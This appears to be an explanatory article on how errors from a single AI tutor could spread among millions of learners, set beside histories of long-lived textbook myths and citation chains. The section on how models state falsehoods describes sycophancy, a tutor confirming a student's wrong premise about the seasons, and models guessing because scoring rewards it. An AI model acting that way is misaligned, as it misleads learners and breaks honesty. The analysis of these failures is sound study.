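# How errors spread when a single AI tutor teaches millions of learners

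## AI tutors, their learners and the mistakes they make

An AI tutor is software that uses a large language model to explain a subject, answer questions or give feedback to a learner. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations of whatever a user types. Some AI tutors are products for schools, such as Khanmigo, which the non-profit Khan Academy launched in 2023. Others are general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that people also use for study. The SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a Stanford University brief from August 2026, makes the same distinction between general-purpose tools and tools for teaching. Both kinds can present a model's mistakes to learners.

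Teaching software predates language models by decades. Its developers had to foresee every mistake a student might make and write the hint in advance, which Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) call an authoring problem in *Turning Errors into Successes*. This was slow and expensive, but somebody had read each hint before any student did. A language model writes its explanations on the spot, usually with nobody checking them, and the same model can serve millions of learners at once. Teachers and textbooks get things wrong too, but a mistake that one AI tutor repeats could reach a larger share of a generation than any single teacher or book has, and some of those learners may still believe it as adults.

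### How many people learn from AI tutors

People use general chatbots for tutoring on a large scale. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research from Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, reports that in mid-2025 more than 700 million weekly users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day. About one message in ten involved tutoring, or some 250 million a day. By August 2026 more than one billion people were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

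OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) gives more recent figures on study alone. In the United States, ChatGPT receives more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year, and more than 180 million a week in summer. Worldwide, people of all ages test themselves in as many as 70 million conversations a week. In 36% of those, or up to 25 million a week, the learner is checking a possible misconception. These figures count messages and conversations, so they cannot be converted into a number of learners. OpenAI also says it cannot yet tell how much of this use is practice and how much is looking for quick answers.

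El Salvador has the most explicit plan to use one model across a whole school system. In December 2025 xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, announced that it would bring its chatbot Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over one million students within two years. By September 2026 the government's AI-tutor programme had reached a little over 1,000 schools. President Nayib Bukele's target for reaching the rest was 18 months, according to *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* (Carranza, 2026). That would be about March 2028, some three months after xAI's deadline.

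It is unclear how many of those pupils use Grok. The programme predates the agreement with xAI. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) reports that it started with ten schools in 2024 and has a goal of about 500,000 students, half of xAI's figure. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) lists Grok as one of three suppliers, alongside Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs. The public counts are of schools in the programme, so a pupil in one of them may be using Grok, another product or several. Pupils in 171 pilot schools scored close to German and Swedish averages on an international test, but Carranza reports that Bukele himself said the schools were not a representative sample and that AI tutors could not take all the credit.

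### Enrolment and use

Enrolment figures don't measure how often pupils read what an AI tutor writes. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a randomised trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school. Pupils in those grades who were behind in mathematics spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy exercises, with Khanmigo one click away. The other grades kept their usual remedial work. Khan Academy had set the tutor to offer hints and questions but not answers.

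The researchers could match messages to exercise logs for 563 pupils in the second year. Ninety-six percent had messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil did so on only 33% of the days they practised and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, while 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts.

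Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as Khan Academy practice achieves without an AI tutor. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Khan, emphasizes a larger figure, 0.14, which is the implied gain for pupils who took part for a full year. How often pupils messaged the tutor matters more for the spread of errors than either figure. Across the whole group, pupils sent a message in 9,362 of the 56,362 sessions in which they made a mistake. At that rate, if Khanmigo gave the same wrong explanation of a step whenever a pupil asked about it, a million sessions with a mistake on that step would produce at most about 166,000 wrong explanations.

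Usage in other school programmes looks similar or worse. LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* quotes Susanna Loeb, who directs Stanford's centre for tutoring research, as saying that researchers' "biggest finding is that the take-up is very low." The article reports that in one programme the centre studied, students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the planned two sessions of 30 minutes.

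Low use limits exposure to errors, but use may rise because developers are trying to increase it. In January 2026, Khan Academy began opening the Khanmigo chat window by default, and Oreopoulos and Low detected no effect on how often pupils wrote. After the trial's sessions ended, it rolled out a larger redesign that starts Khanmigo automatically during practice. Tutors that step in unasked may also help students learn. Asher and colleagues had 400 adults practise setting up equations. Those whose AI tutor intervened after each error and used questions to guide them to the right answer later scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on similar questions than those who only read explanations. The researchers had given the tutor the correct equation and an explanation for every problem, a safeguard that a general chatbot lacks when a student types in a worksheet question. Chatbot traffic also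 differs from school enrolment in that every one of those homework messages is a case of actual use.

### How a model comes to state something false

A language model builds an answer from small fragments of text. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Developers first train the model to predict ordinary writing, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. Many products add web search or a calculator, but the basic procedure does not check finished sentences against the facts, so it produces false sentences the same way it produces true ones.

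The falsehood was often already in the training text. For example, some old window panes are thicker at the bottom because older methods of making glass left the panes uneven, and glaziers often set the thick edge at the bottom. Many people have read instead that the glass flowed down slowly over the centuries, but glass doesn't visibly flow at room temperature. If the training text repeats the myth far more often than the rebuttal, the model becomes more likely to produce the myth. Developers can train a model against falsehoods they know about, but this leaves the obscure ones in place.

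In other cases, the training text contained too little information. Suppose a student asks in which year two minor states signed a trade treaty. The question calls for a year, so some year will come out as the most probable answer even if the model has no reliable record of the event. Training can teach a model to admit ignorance, but scoring rules may reward guessing instead. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, then a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points more on average than "I don't know".

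The learner can also supply the falsehood. A student in Europe who asks why summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun has the facts backwards, since the Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July. A good tutor would correct the mistake, but a model may instead explain how the shorter distance warms the northern half of the planet. This tendency to go along with what a user says or assumes, even when it is wrong, is called sycophancy. Training on human ratings can strengthen it, because people tend to rate agreement highly. Learners are more likely to prompt it than people who already know the subject, because they hold more false premises. They also explain themselves poorly. Asher and colleagues point out that a tutor has to infer misconceptions from ambiguous input. A pupil may type only "48", for example.

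### Slips and systematic errors

The software usually picks the next fragment partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers on different days. Some errors are therefore one-off slips, such as a minus sign dropped in one conversation but not in the next hundred. A systematic error is one the tutor makes repeatedly when the same topic comes up. To tell them apart, a tester can ask the question many times, in fresh conversations and in varied wording, and count how often the error appears. An error that appears in one conversation out of 200 is a slip, and one that appears in 180 of them is systematic, but an error's frequency can also fall anywhere between the two.

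The origin of a mistake gives some clue to whether it is systematic. A myth from the training text is likely to be systematic, since every learner is talking to a model with the same training. Guesses are harder to classify. If the model has no good candidate for the year of the treaty, its answers may scatter, and students who compare notes will find different dates and grow suspicious. If one wrong year looks plausible, most of the class may get that one. Errors from sycophancy depend on what the learner already believes. A student with no view about what causes the seasons may get a correct account, while one who thinks the cause is the Earth's distance from the Sun gets confirmation. If a misconception is common, the tutor may confirm it for thousands of learners.

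### From the tutor to a lasting belief

A false statement in a chat window does lasting harm only if several other things happen afterward. We can follow an error through five stages, using the glass myth as an example.

1. The error enters the tutor. The training text contains the myth, the model reproduces it, and nobody at the company notices before release.
2. Learners meet it. This takes a learner who opens the tutor, raises the topic and gets the wrong version of the answer. The Khanmigo trial suggests that a large share of enrolled pupils may drop out at this point.
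3. They believe it. The share of exposed learners who come to believe or use an error is its uptake. Prior knowledge, a teacher in the room or a habit of checking could all lower it. The OECD (2026), reporting on its PISA tests of 15-year-olds, found that among frequent users of AI, those who used it to learn and had been taught to judge its output tended to do better than those without such guidance. That is a correlation, and it concerns test scores and not belief in any particular error.
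4. They pass it on. A student repeats the claim to a younger brother, puts it in an essay or a video, or becomes a teacher and tells a class. From then on the error has carriers that the company does not control.
5. Somebody corrects it. The company may issue a patch, meaning any change to a deployed model or its surrounding software that removes a known fault. A patch protects the next learner who asks about windows. The one who asked last spring still believes that glass flows, and will go on believing it until a correction reaches them too.

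An entrenched error is a false belief that keeps spreading, or stays widespread, after its original source has been corrected. This can happen because correcting the tutor does not by itself correct the learners it has already taught.

### One tutor compared with a thousand teachers

Human teachers also make mistakes, so a fair comparison assumes that they and the AI tutor are equally accurate. Suppose there are a million learners, and any given source has a 2% chance of teaching a particular statement falsely. In the first case, 1,000 teachers who make mistakes independently each teach 1,000 learners. In the second, one AI tutor teaches everyone. The example assumes for now that all the learners hear the statement and believe what they hear, which exaggerates the harm in both cases.

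On average, the 1,000 teachers and the single tutor mislead the same number of learners. About 20 of the teachers will get the statement wrong, and with 1,000 learners each, they will mislead 20,000. The single tutor has a 2% chance of misleading all one million learners, which also averages 20,000.

The spread around that average is very different. With N learners divided equally among k independent sources, each with error probability p, the standard deviation of the number misled is N × √(p(1 − p)/k). For 1,000 teachers it is about 4,400, so the number misled will usually fall between 11,000 and 29,000. For one tutor it is 140,000, because there is a 98% chance that the tutor misleads nobody and a 2% chance that it misleads everybody.

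Over a curriculum of 1,000 statements, the single tutor teaches about 20 falsehoods to all million learners. Each teacher also teaches about 20, so an individual learner is no worse off with the tutor. But the teachers' falsehoods differ from class to class. If a learner repeats one to someone from another class, there is a 98% chance that the other person was taught the true version, which gives them both a reason to look it up. The single tutor's learners all share the same 20 errors, so ordinary conversation among them will not expose those errors.

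One advantage of the single tutor is that its faults are easier to repair. Its developer has 20 faults to find, and one patch for each stops the tutor from teaching it to anyone. The 1,000 teachers have about 20,000 faults between them, and each repair reaches only one classroom.

The analysis so far assumes that the tutor is either always right or always wrong about a given statement, but real models' answers vary with wording and chance. The table shows the effect of this variation when the overall error rate stays at 2% and only the distribution of errors changes. In every row, an average of 20,000 learners per statement are misled.

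| Source | How the errors fall | Standard deviation (learners) | Chance that another learner heard the true version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent teachers | Each teacher is wrong on 2% of statements | 4,400 | 98% (someone from another class) |
| One tutor | Wrong on 2% of statements, in every conversation | 140,000 | 0% |
| One tutor | Wrong on 4% of statements, in half of conversations | 98,000 | 50% |
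| One tutor | Wrong on 20% of statements, in one conversation in ten | 40,000 | 90% |
| One tutor | Wrong on any statement, in 2% of conversations | 140 | 98% |

The bottom row shows a tutor that makes only slips, and it is more predictable than the thousand teachers. Its learners disagree about everything it gets wrong, and a learner who asks twice will usually get the right answer the second time. A headline accuracy of 98% is therefore a poor guide to the danger of a shared error. That danger depends on whether the remaining 2% falls on the same statements each time, which an evaluation that asks each question only once cannot show. Real tutors presumably belong somewhere in the middle rows, with some errors like those near the top of the table and many like those near the bottom.

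The comparison also idealises the teachers by treating their errors as independent. Actual teachers attend the same training colleges and work from the same books, so their mistakes tend to coincide. If the correlation between any two teachers' errors on a statement were only 0.1, the standard deviation for the thousand teachers would rise from 4,400 to about 44,000, slightly more than that of the tutor in the fourth row. Textbooks were one of the main ways that shared errors spread through schools long before AI tutors.

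## Errors in textbooks: how they arose and how long they lasted

Historians and psychologists have traced a few false claims through generations of textbooks and can say where each came from, how authors copied it and what, if anything, got rid of it. The claims include a miscount of human chromosomes, a wrong size for an early horse, a wrong definition in statistics, a distorted account of a murder and a theory about how children learn. Most of these became textbook myths, which are false or badly distorted claims that textbooks repeat after specialists have refuted them. The chromosome count is a partial exception because specialists also believed it for 33 years.

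### Forty-eight chromosomes

Chromosomes are tightly packed lengths of DNA in the nucleus of a cell. They lie tangled together for most of the cell's life and shorten enough to count only when it divides. Before 1923, guesses at the number of human chromosomes ranged from 8 to 64, according to Distillations' *Joe Hin Tjio Counts Chromosomes* (2024).

Theophilus Painter, a biologist at the University of Texas, tried to settle how many chromosomes humans have by examining testicular cells, which divide constantly to produce sperm. A former student of his had castrated three men at an asylum in Austin and rushed the tissue to Painter's laboratory. Painter infused it with wax and cut it into slices thin enough to let light through, which also cut some of the chromosomes into pieces. He counted 46 on some slides and 48 on others, could not decide between them, and eventually published 48.

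Painter had some reason to prefer 48 to 46. *History and evolution of cytogenetics* recounts that Hans de Winiwarter had reported 47 chromosomes in the testis in 1912 but had missed the Y chromosome, which Painter found, and adding it gives 48. But Painter noted in 1923 that his best cells showed only 46.

Textbooks around the world adopted Painter's count of 48 chromosomes. Researchers kept checking it, and at least 40 studies confirmed it over the next 33 years. So many studies could confirm a wrong count because counting crowded chromosomes takes judgement. A bent shape may be one chromosome or two that overlap. An observer who expects 48 has a reason to look again and split a doubtful shape after reaching 46, but no reason to continue after reaching 48. Observers can make each of these decisions honestly and still bias the total toward 48.

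Something similar happened in Sweden shortly before the correction. Tjio and Levan's *The Chromosome Number of Man* (1956) reports that three colleagues studying liver cells from human embryos had suspended their work because they repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes and could not find all 48. Genetics Unzipped's *The case of the missing human chromosomes* gives a more flattering version, in which the group was already convinced that Painter was wrong and told Levan so. The 1956 paper is the better evidence because it dates from within a year of the events. In both accounts, the group did not publish its count. Better methods did not guarantee a correct count either. In 1952 T. C. Hsu introduced a way of spreading chromosomes apart by treating the cells with a dilute solution, but he still reported 48.

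The 40 studies were less independent than they look because the people who ran them all knew the accepted answer. The researchers therefore made the same mistakes, like teachers who trained at the same colleges.

Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan solved the problem by making the chromosomes easier to count. They grew lung cells from four human embryos and added colchicine, a plant compound that halts cells in mid-division. They limited Hsu's treatment to a minute or two to keep the outlines sharp, and squashed the cells gently instead of slicing them. Of 265 dividing cells, all but four had 46 chromosomes. They still declined to generalise to the whole species until someone had checked cells from the testis. They also noted that one of Hsu's photographs, printed in a 1953 book, fitted 46 better than 48, as did many older pictures. According to Distillations, Tjio later went through old textbooks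 and could plainly count 46 in some of their illustrations, even though the books gave the number as 48.

Specialists accepted 46 as the human chromosome count within a few years, with almost no dissent. There is much less documentation of how quickly school textbooks followed, but conditions favoured a correction. Other laboratories could repeat the count with the new method, and textbook authors only had to change one number. Doctors also came to need the right figure, because Down syndrome results from an extra copy of chromosome 21, and recognising an extra chromosome requires knowing the usual total.

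### A horse the size of a fox terrier

With the chromosomes, researchers at least repeated the observation. The fox terrier is a case of plain copying.

*Hyracotherium*, a small early relative of the horse, lived more than 50 million years ago. Schoolbook authors used to describe it as the size of a fox terrier. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould found the comparison in almost every book he looked at, then realised that neither he nor anyone he knew had any idea how big a fox terrier was. He concluded that the authors probably didn't know either and had copied the phrase from earlier books. His essay, "The Case of the Creeping Fox Terrier Clone", appeared in *Natural History* in the late 1980s and again in a 1991 collection. Skeptophilia's *Myths, mammals, and extinctions* (2019) discusses the comparison as an example of a scientific urban legend.

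Earlier writers had compared *Hyracotherium* to a fox. At some point, as Princehouse and Kessel recall in a scholars' mailing-list exchange about Gould's work, the comparison changed to a fox terrier, and generations of textbook authors then repeated it.

The comparison of *Hyracotherium* to a fox terrier is useful evidence of copying because it is arbitrary. Two authors who write that the Earth orbits the Sun may have learned it separately. But an author who looked up the size of *Hyracotherium* could have compared it with a beagle, a lamb or a large cat, or given its height. Suppose there are ten equally likely comparisons and five authors choose independently. The chance that all five pick the same one is 10 × (1/10)⁵, or one in 10,000. When nearly every author picks the fox terrier, copying is by far the better explanation.

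An author who copies a phrase from an older book without checking it may well copy the surrounding account too. The comparison to a dog mattered little in itself, but the account of horse evolution around it contained an error. Books commonly showed the horse's history as a single line of steady improvement, while the fossils form a branching tree in which most branches died out.

Gould's essay exposed the copying, but it is unclear how many authors then dropped the comparison. They had little reason to hurry, since teachers would not have complained about it and pupils would not have lost marks for repeating it.

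### The meaning of "statistically significant"

Psychologists use significance tests to judge whether a result, such as a difference between two groups, could easily have come from the luck of random sampling. They begin by assuming that there is no real effect, an assumption known as the null hypothesis. They then calculate the p value:

p = P(a result at least this extreme, given that there is no real effect)

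By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. Many textbook authors tell beginners this means there is less than a 5% probability that the result is due to chance, which critics call the odds-against-chance fallacy. The p value is the probability of the data assuming that only chance is at work, but these authors describe it as the probability, given the data, that chance produced them.

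A 5% significance level can differ greatly from the share of significant results that are due to chance. If 1,000 studies are run, 100 might look for an effect that exists and 900 for one that doesn't. If the studies detect 80% of the real effects, they produce 80 significant results. Another 45, or 5% of the 900, will be significant by chance. So 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, are due to chance.

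It is hard to say which textbook first contained the mistake, but warnings about misuse of significance tests go back to at least 1960. *Failing Grade* (Cassidy, Dimova and colleagues, 2019) cites warnings published in 1960 and 1966, an American Psychological Association task force from 1996 and a statement by the American Statistical Association from 2016. It also cites two studies of how well people in the field understood p values. In the 1986 study, 97% of research psychologists made at least one mistake about what a p value means. In the 2002 study, 90% of research psychologists, 80% of methodology teachers and 100% of students did. The students may have forgotten the right definition, or they may have remembered a wrong one.

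To find out which was more likely, Cassidy and colleagues collected 30 introductory psychology textbooks, including the best-sellers in the United States and Canada for 2017–18. They searched the main text, sidebars, appendices and glossaries. If a book defined the term more than once, they graded the definition a reader was most likely to see, choosing the main text over a sidebar and a sidebar over a glossary. Three of the researchers, all of whom had taught the subject, independently checked every passage against a published list of fallacies and then met to discuss their disagreements.

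Two of the 30 books did not define or explain the term. Twenty-five of the other 28 contained at least one fallacy, which is the 89% in the paper's subtitle. The most common was the odds-against-chance fallacy, which appeared in 20 of the 25 formal definitions and 24 of the 28 longer explanations. The next most common, the idea that a significant result confirms the researcher's hypothesis, appeared in 10 of the explanations.

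Unlike the fox terrier example, this kind of uniformity does not prove copying. Cassidy and colleagues offer two explanations. Authors may have used similar sources, or anyone simplifying the idea for a novice may tend to write the same fallacy. The second problem would be harder to fix, because an author working alone from good sources could still make the mistake. A language model explaining the term in one sentence to a seventeen-year-old could make it for the same reason.

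Some statisticians would judge the books less harshly. Pegler (2019), in *Failing grade, or a C+?*, praises the survey but offers what he calls a tentative defence of the definition that it counts as wrong. A charitable reader could take "due to chance" as shorthand for "what chance alone would produce", which is close to the correct meaning. But a student meeting the sentence for the first time can't know that it is shorthand, and the plain reading gives the wrong answer in the example of the 1,000 studies.

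The error was still present in 2018, at least 57 years after critics began to complain in print. Cassidy and colleagues conclude that the corrections had not reached the people who write introductory books. They found that many of the passages could be fixed just by stating that the test assumes the null hypothesis is true and deleting whatever contradicted that. They also suggested leaving the term out of introductory books and teaching it in a statistics course instead.

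### Kitty Genovese and psychology's famous stories

Early on 13 March 1964, Winston Moseley murdered Kitty Genovese in Queens, New York. Two weeks later, Martin Gansberg reported on the front page of *The New York Times* that 38 citizens had watched the attacks for more than half an hour without calling the police. The story prompted the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley to begin their experiments on the bystander effect, the tendency of people to help less when others are present. Textbooks have presented the story alongside those experiments ever since.

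Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, examined ten of the most popular undergraduate textbooks. All ten told the story and said that nobody intervened or called the police before Genovese was dead. Almost all said that the 38 witnesses watched from their windows. Such accounts rely heavily on Gansberg's article. Manning and colleagues cite an earlier study of another famous story, the "Little Albert" experiment on fear in an infant, which found that textbook writers tend to rely on secondary sources and to keep a story simple so that students stay interested. Once a version is established, later authors repeat it.

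The trial records differ from this account. Five witnesses from the overlooking apartments testified, and three of them had seen Genovese and Moseley together. None described seeing a stabbing. One shouted at Moseley and frightened him off, after which Genovese got up and walked unsteadily round the corner of the building, out of sight. The second attack took place in a stairwell, where only one known witness could have seen it. Genovese was still alive when the police arrived. A man who was 15 at the time later swore that his father had telephoned the police after the first attack.

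This does not clear the neighbours entirely. The assistant district attorney at the time said prosecutors found only about half a dozen people who had seen anything they could use, but he thought many had heard the screams, possibly more than 38. The reports of early calls to the police come from people recalling the night decades later. Manning and colleagues claim only that the available evidence doesn't support the textbook version. They add that experiments support the bystander effect independently of the story.

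Doubts had appeared in print long before the 2007 article. In 1984 a *Daily News* reporter questioned how many people had seen anything. But the 2007 article presented the objections, with the trial evidence, in a leading journal in the same field as the textbooks that carried the story, so it is a reasonable starting point for measuring how fast textbook authors respond.

A team led by the psychologist Christopher Ferguson surveyed 24 leading introductory psychology textbooks in editions available in 2012. *Introductory psychology textbooks accused of spreading myths and liberal-leaning bias* (Jarrett, 2016) reports that nearly half repeated the Genovese myth. (Jarrett gives the number of witnesses as 33, so a detail changed even in an article about the error.) The fall from ten books out of ten to fewer than half is not good evidence of quick progress, because the two samples are not comparable.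 Manning and colleagues looked at social psychology textbooks, where the story has a natural place, while Ferguson's team looked at introductions to the whole subject, some of which may never have told it.

*Psychology textbooks still misrepresent famous experiments and controversial debates* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later, more direct comparison by Jeffrey Brown and Ferguson. In 2018 they asked 393 psychology professors which topics introductory textbooks covered badly. Thirty-four replied, and the researchers chose 11 topics from their answers. These included current controversies, such as the effects of violent video games, and historical stories, such as those of Genovese, Little Albert and Phineas Gage, the railway worker who survived an iron rod through his brain. Two raters then scored the coverage in 16 books from 2018 and, five years later, in 18 newer ones.

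By 2023, coverage of Genovese and video games had improved, but coverage of corporal punishment and brain plasticity (the brain's capacity to change with experience) had become more biased. The clearest trend was for publishers to omit troublesome topics. Omitting a topic keeps a book from misleading its readers about it, but doesn't help a student who later hears about the 38 witnesses from a parent or in a film.

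These findings are weak evidence. With 16 and 18 books, a different result for one book changes a percentage by about six points, and Brown names the reliance on two professors' judgement as the main limitation. The scoring scale also combines coverage and bias in a single score. The lowest score meant that a book left the topic out, and the highest meant that its coverage was free of bias. Books sometimes did well on biological topics because they didn't cover them.

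What the researchers were measuring is also disputed. According to the abstract of the Brown and Ferguson paper, the errors tend to make psychology look more consistent than it is and to favour politically progressive views. Stewart-Williams reproduces the abstract with approval in *Misinformation in Intro Psych Textbooks*. Jarrett, writing about the earlier survey, objects that its topics were chosen subjectively, which weakens any claim about an ideological agenda. This objection is strongest where specialists still disagree. Whether a paragraph on video games is one-sided, for example, depends on how strong the rater thinks the evidence is, and Brown and Ferguson were already convinced that textbooks covered that topic badly when they began the project. The objection matters less for the Genovese murder, because anyone can compare a textbook's account with the trial transcript.

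Counting omissions as errors creates a similar problem. In the 24-book survey, nearly three quarters of the books failed to challenge the beliefs that people use only 10% of their brains or that listening to Mozart makes them smarter, but a book that never mentions a myth does not teach it. The Genovese figure is a better measure of textbook error because it counts books that told the false story.

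### Learning styles

According to the theory of learning styles, each pupil takes in information best through a preferred channel, usually seeing, hearing or moving, and teachers should match their lessons to it. Researchers have not found that this matching improves results more than giving everyone a well-structured lesson. In this case, unlike the others, teachers and their trainers now do much of the spreading.

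Learning styles theory has a less clear origin than the errors that began with Painter's slides and Gansberg's article. Part of its appeal comes from its resemblance to real research, and people often confuse it with psychologist Howard Gardner's "multiple intelligences." Gardner has written that he described intelligence as having several facets, and that others turned his work into a prescription for teaching and merged it with learning styles.

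A survey published in 2025 shows that belief in learning styles remains widespread. Researchers asked more than 1,200 primary teachers in 11 countries, including Canada, Kazakhstan and Taiwan, about 21 misconceptions about the brain. *The Top 5 Myths Elementary Teachers Believe About the Science of Learning* (Sparks, 2025) reports that nine in ten believed that pupils need teaching matched to their learning styles, or that they have multiple intelligences. Learning styles was among five misconceptions that at least three quarters of the teachers held. Most of the teachers said they had learned about these ideas in formal training or professional development rather than from the media.

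A survey answer does not show how somebody teaches, and teachers may partly be agreeing with something true, such as that pupils have preferences. But the source they named helps explain why refutations have had so little effect. Kristin Simmers, a learning scientist at the University of Connecticut who was not involved in the survey, has found similar beliefs among American trainees, many of whom began their courses years or decades after researchers had debunked some of the myths. If teachers pick up the idea in training, each new class of trainees learns it again. Language models also learn from lesson plans that assume it.

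Classroom experience can also seem to confirm the theory of learning styles, which it doesn't do for a wrong chromosome count. Simmers describes a teacher who relied on worksheets, then heard about learning styles and added videos and hands-on activities. The pupils may well learn more, because the lesson now presents the material to all of them in several ways, but the teacher credits the theory for the improvement.

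### Ordinary mistakes and the six-year book

Famous myths are only a small part of the errors in textbooks. For a review published in 2001, the physicist John Hubisz and colleagues at North Carolina State University spent at least two years reading 12 of the most popular American middle-school science books. An estimated 80% of the country's middle-school pupils used these books, an average of nearly 7% per book, according to *Middle School Science Texts Full of Errors, Review Finds* (Galley, 2001).

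Some of the mistakes were harmless production errors, such as a photograph of the singer Linda Ronstadt captioned as a silicon crystal. Others were more serious. One book gave the wrong formula for the volume of a sphere and asked pupils to find the volume of an object from only two of its dimensions. Wong's *Science Textbooks Fail Students* reports a misstatement of Newton's first law and experiments that could not have worked.

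Hubisz blamed the errors on the way publishers made the books, with too many people writing at once, some of them not knowing the science, and nobody checking the whole. When his team contacted people listed as authors, none would claim to have written the book, and some had not known they were listed. Some had read parts of the text as reviewers, criticised it severely and heard nothing more. A representative of the publishers' association replied that a textbook needs a wider range of expertise than one person has, so different writers may prepare its chapters in parallel. According to the reviewers, the publishers either dismissed the errors or made empty promises to fix them in later editions.

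Once a school has bought a book, a mistake in it can last as long as the copies do. Viadero (1991), in *Texas Board Delays Decision on Error-Filled History Texts*, describes how more than 230 factual errors in new American history books nearly reached schools. Over half were wrong dates. One teacher's edition said that the United States had settled the Korean War by using the atomic bomb; its publisher said that the words "could have" had dropped out of the sentence. A state committee had already found some mistakes in the books but recommended adopting them. The longer list came from a history professor hired by two conservative textbook critics. Texas was then the third-largest buyer of textbooks in the country, many other states adopted the books it approved, and an approved book typically stayed in use for at least six years. The state's education commissioner proposed that publishers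 pay for an independent editor and a fine for each error.

This replacement cycle limits how long old copies can keep an error in classrooms. Suppose that schools keep each book for six years and replace a sixth of their stock every year, and that a corrected edition comes out two years after a refutation. The last wrong copy then leaves the classroom eight years after the refutation, and the average one after five. Delays by publishers would add something, but old stock alone cannot explain an error that lasts anywhere near 57 years. An error lasts that long only if authors keep writing it into new books. The developer of an AI tutor has no old copies to wait for, so the more relevant danger is that a new model may repeat the falsehood, as new books did, after learning it from the same texts.

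Publishers sometimes correct errors quickly. In *Error carried forward* (Marshall, 2022), a British science teacher recalls reporting a string of wrong answers in a new physics textbook, after which the publisher soon sent out a list of corrections. He had less success with a primary-school curriculum in 2020, which taught seven-year-olds that the Earth's mantle is liquid and that Mars has no atmosphere. About 18 months of complaints brought little progress, and for much of that time he could not find anyone responsible for the text who would answer him. The mantle error also appeared on a BBC study page that the curriculum linked to, so a pupil who checked one against the other would have found that they agreed.

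### Lifespans, and the errors that nobody has found

| Error | Refutation | Time in circulation before it | Survival afterwards | What removed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans have 48 chromosomes | 1956 | 33 years | A few years among specialists; unclear in schoolbooks | A method that made counting easy |
| An early horse was the size of a fox terrier | Late 1980s (Gould exposed the copying) | Decades | Unclear | Unclear |
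| Significance gives the odds against chance | Warnings in print by 1960 | About 30 years at most | At least 57 years: in most books on sale in 2017–18 | Nothing by 2018 |
| Thirty-eight witnesses watched Genovese die | Doubts in 1984, trial evidence in 2007 | 20 to 43 years | Nearly half of 24 books in 2012; better coverage by 2023 | Criticism within the discipline, and omission |
| Pupils learn best in their own learning style | Before many of today's teachers trained | Unclear | At least three quarters of teachers surveyed in 2025 | Nothing so far |

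The survival times for significance and learning styles are minimums, because neither error is known to have ended. An average of the figures in the table would be too low for these five cases, but it could be far too high for textbook errors in general, because the five are not a random sample. Gould, Manning and the others wrote about errors that had lasted long enough to be interesting, and people rarely write histories of errors that a publisher corrects within a month.

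Even a careful survey of the textbooks on sale in one year would over-represent long-lived errors. Suppose that authors introduce 110 errors every year, of which 100 last for one year and ten last for 30. At any moment, the books contain about 100 short-lived errors and 300 long-lived ones. A reviewer who found every error would report that three quarters of textbook errors last for decades, although 91% of the errors authors make disappear within a year.

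Errors that nobody has noticed have the opposite effect. They have no refutation date and appear in no table, and some may outlast every case known to historians. Reviewers like Hubisz can only compare a book with what specialists currently accept. If he had reviewed biology textbooks in 1950, he would have marked 48 human chromosomes as correct. Anyone who tests an AI tutor against today's reference answers will likewise miss any error those answers contain.

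## Citation chains that turned weak claims into accepted facts

Textbook authors rarely say where a sentence came from, so Gould had to infer copying from an odd phrase about a fox terrier. Journal articles are easier to trace because their authors give references. A researcher can follow a claim from source to source until reaching data or a dead end. This often reveals a citation chain, in which each author relies on the one before and nobody checks the original.

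In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced a popular estimate of how much of the world lichens cover to a 1987 publication that had not been peer reviewed and offered no evidence for the figure. Seventy-six academic articles had repeated the estimate, and other authors had cited those articles 4,125 times. Some writers gave no source, and some changed the number or its context.

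Tracing citations backwards can locate the origin of a claim, but it misses any contrary evidence that nobody cited. To find that evidence, a researcher has to collect every paper on the claim, cited or not.

### One claim about a muscle disease

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Greenberg traced the citations behind a claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that damages muscle. Many specialists accepted that β-amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in these patients' muscle fibres and injures them. Greenberg searched 766 papers and found 242 that addressed the claim. He extracted each relevant statement and its references, then classified the 675 citations as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

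One of the three kinds of distortion Greenberg describes is citation bias, the systematic neglect of conflicting papers. Four papers from a single laboratory contained data supporting the claim, and six contained data that weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this evidence. The neglected papers included studies of 35 patients by three independent laboratories. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The laboratory behind the supportive papers had also produced two of the critical ones. Its members never cited one of those two papers again, but they cited other data papers on β-amyloid 104 times.

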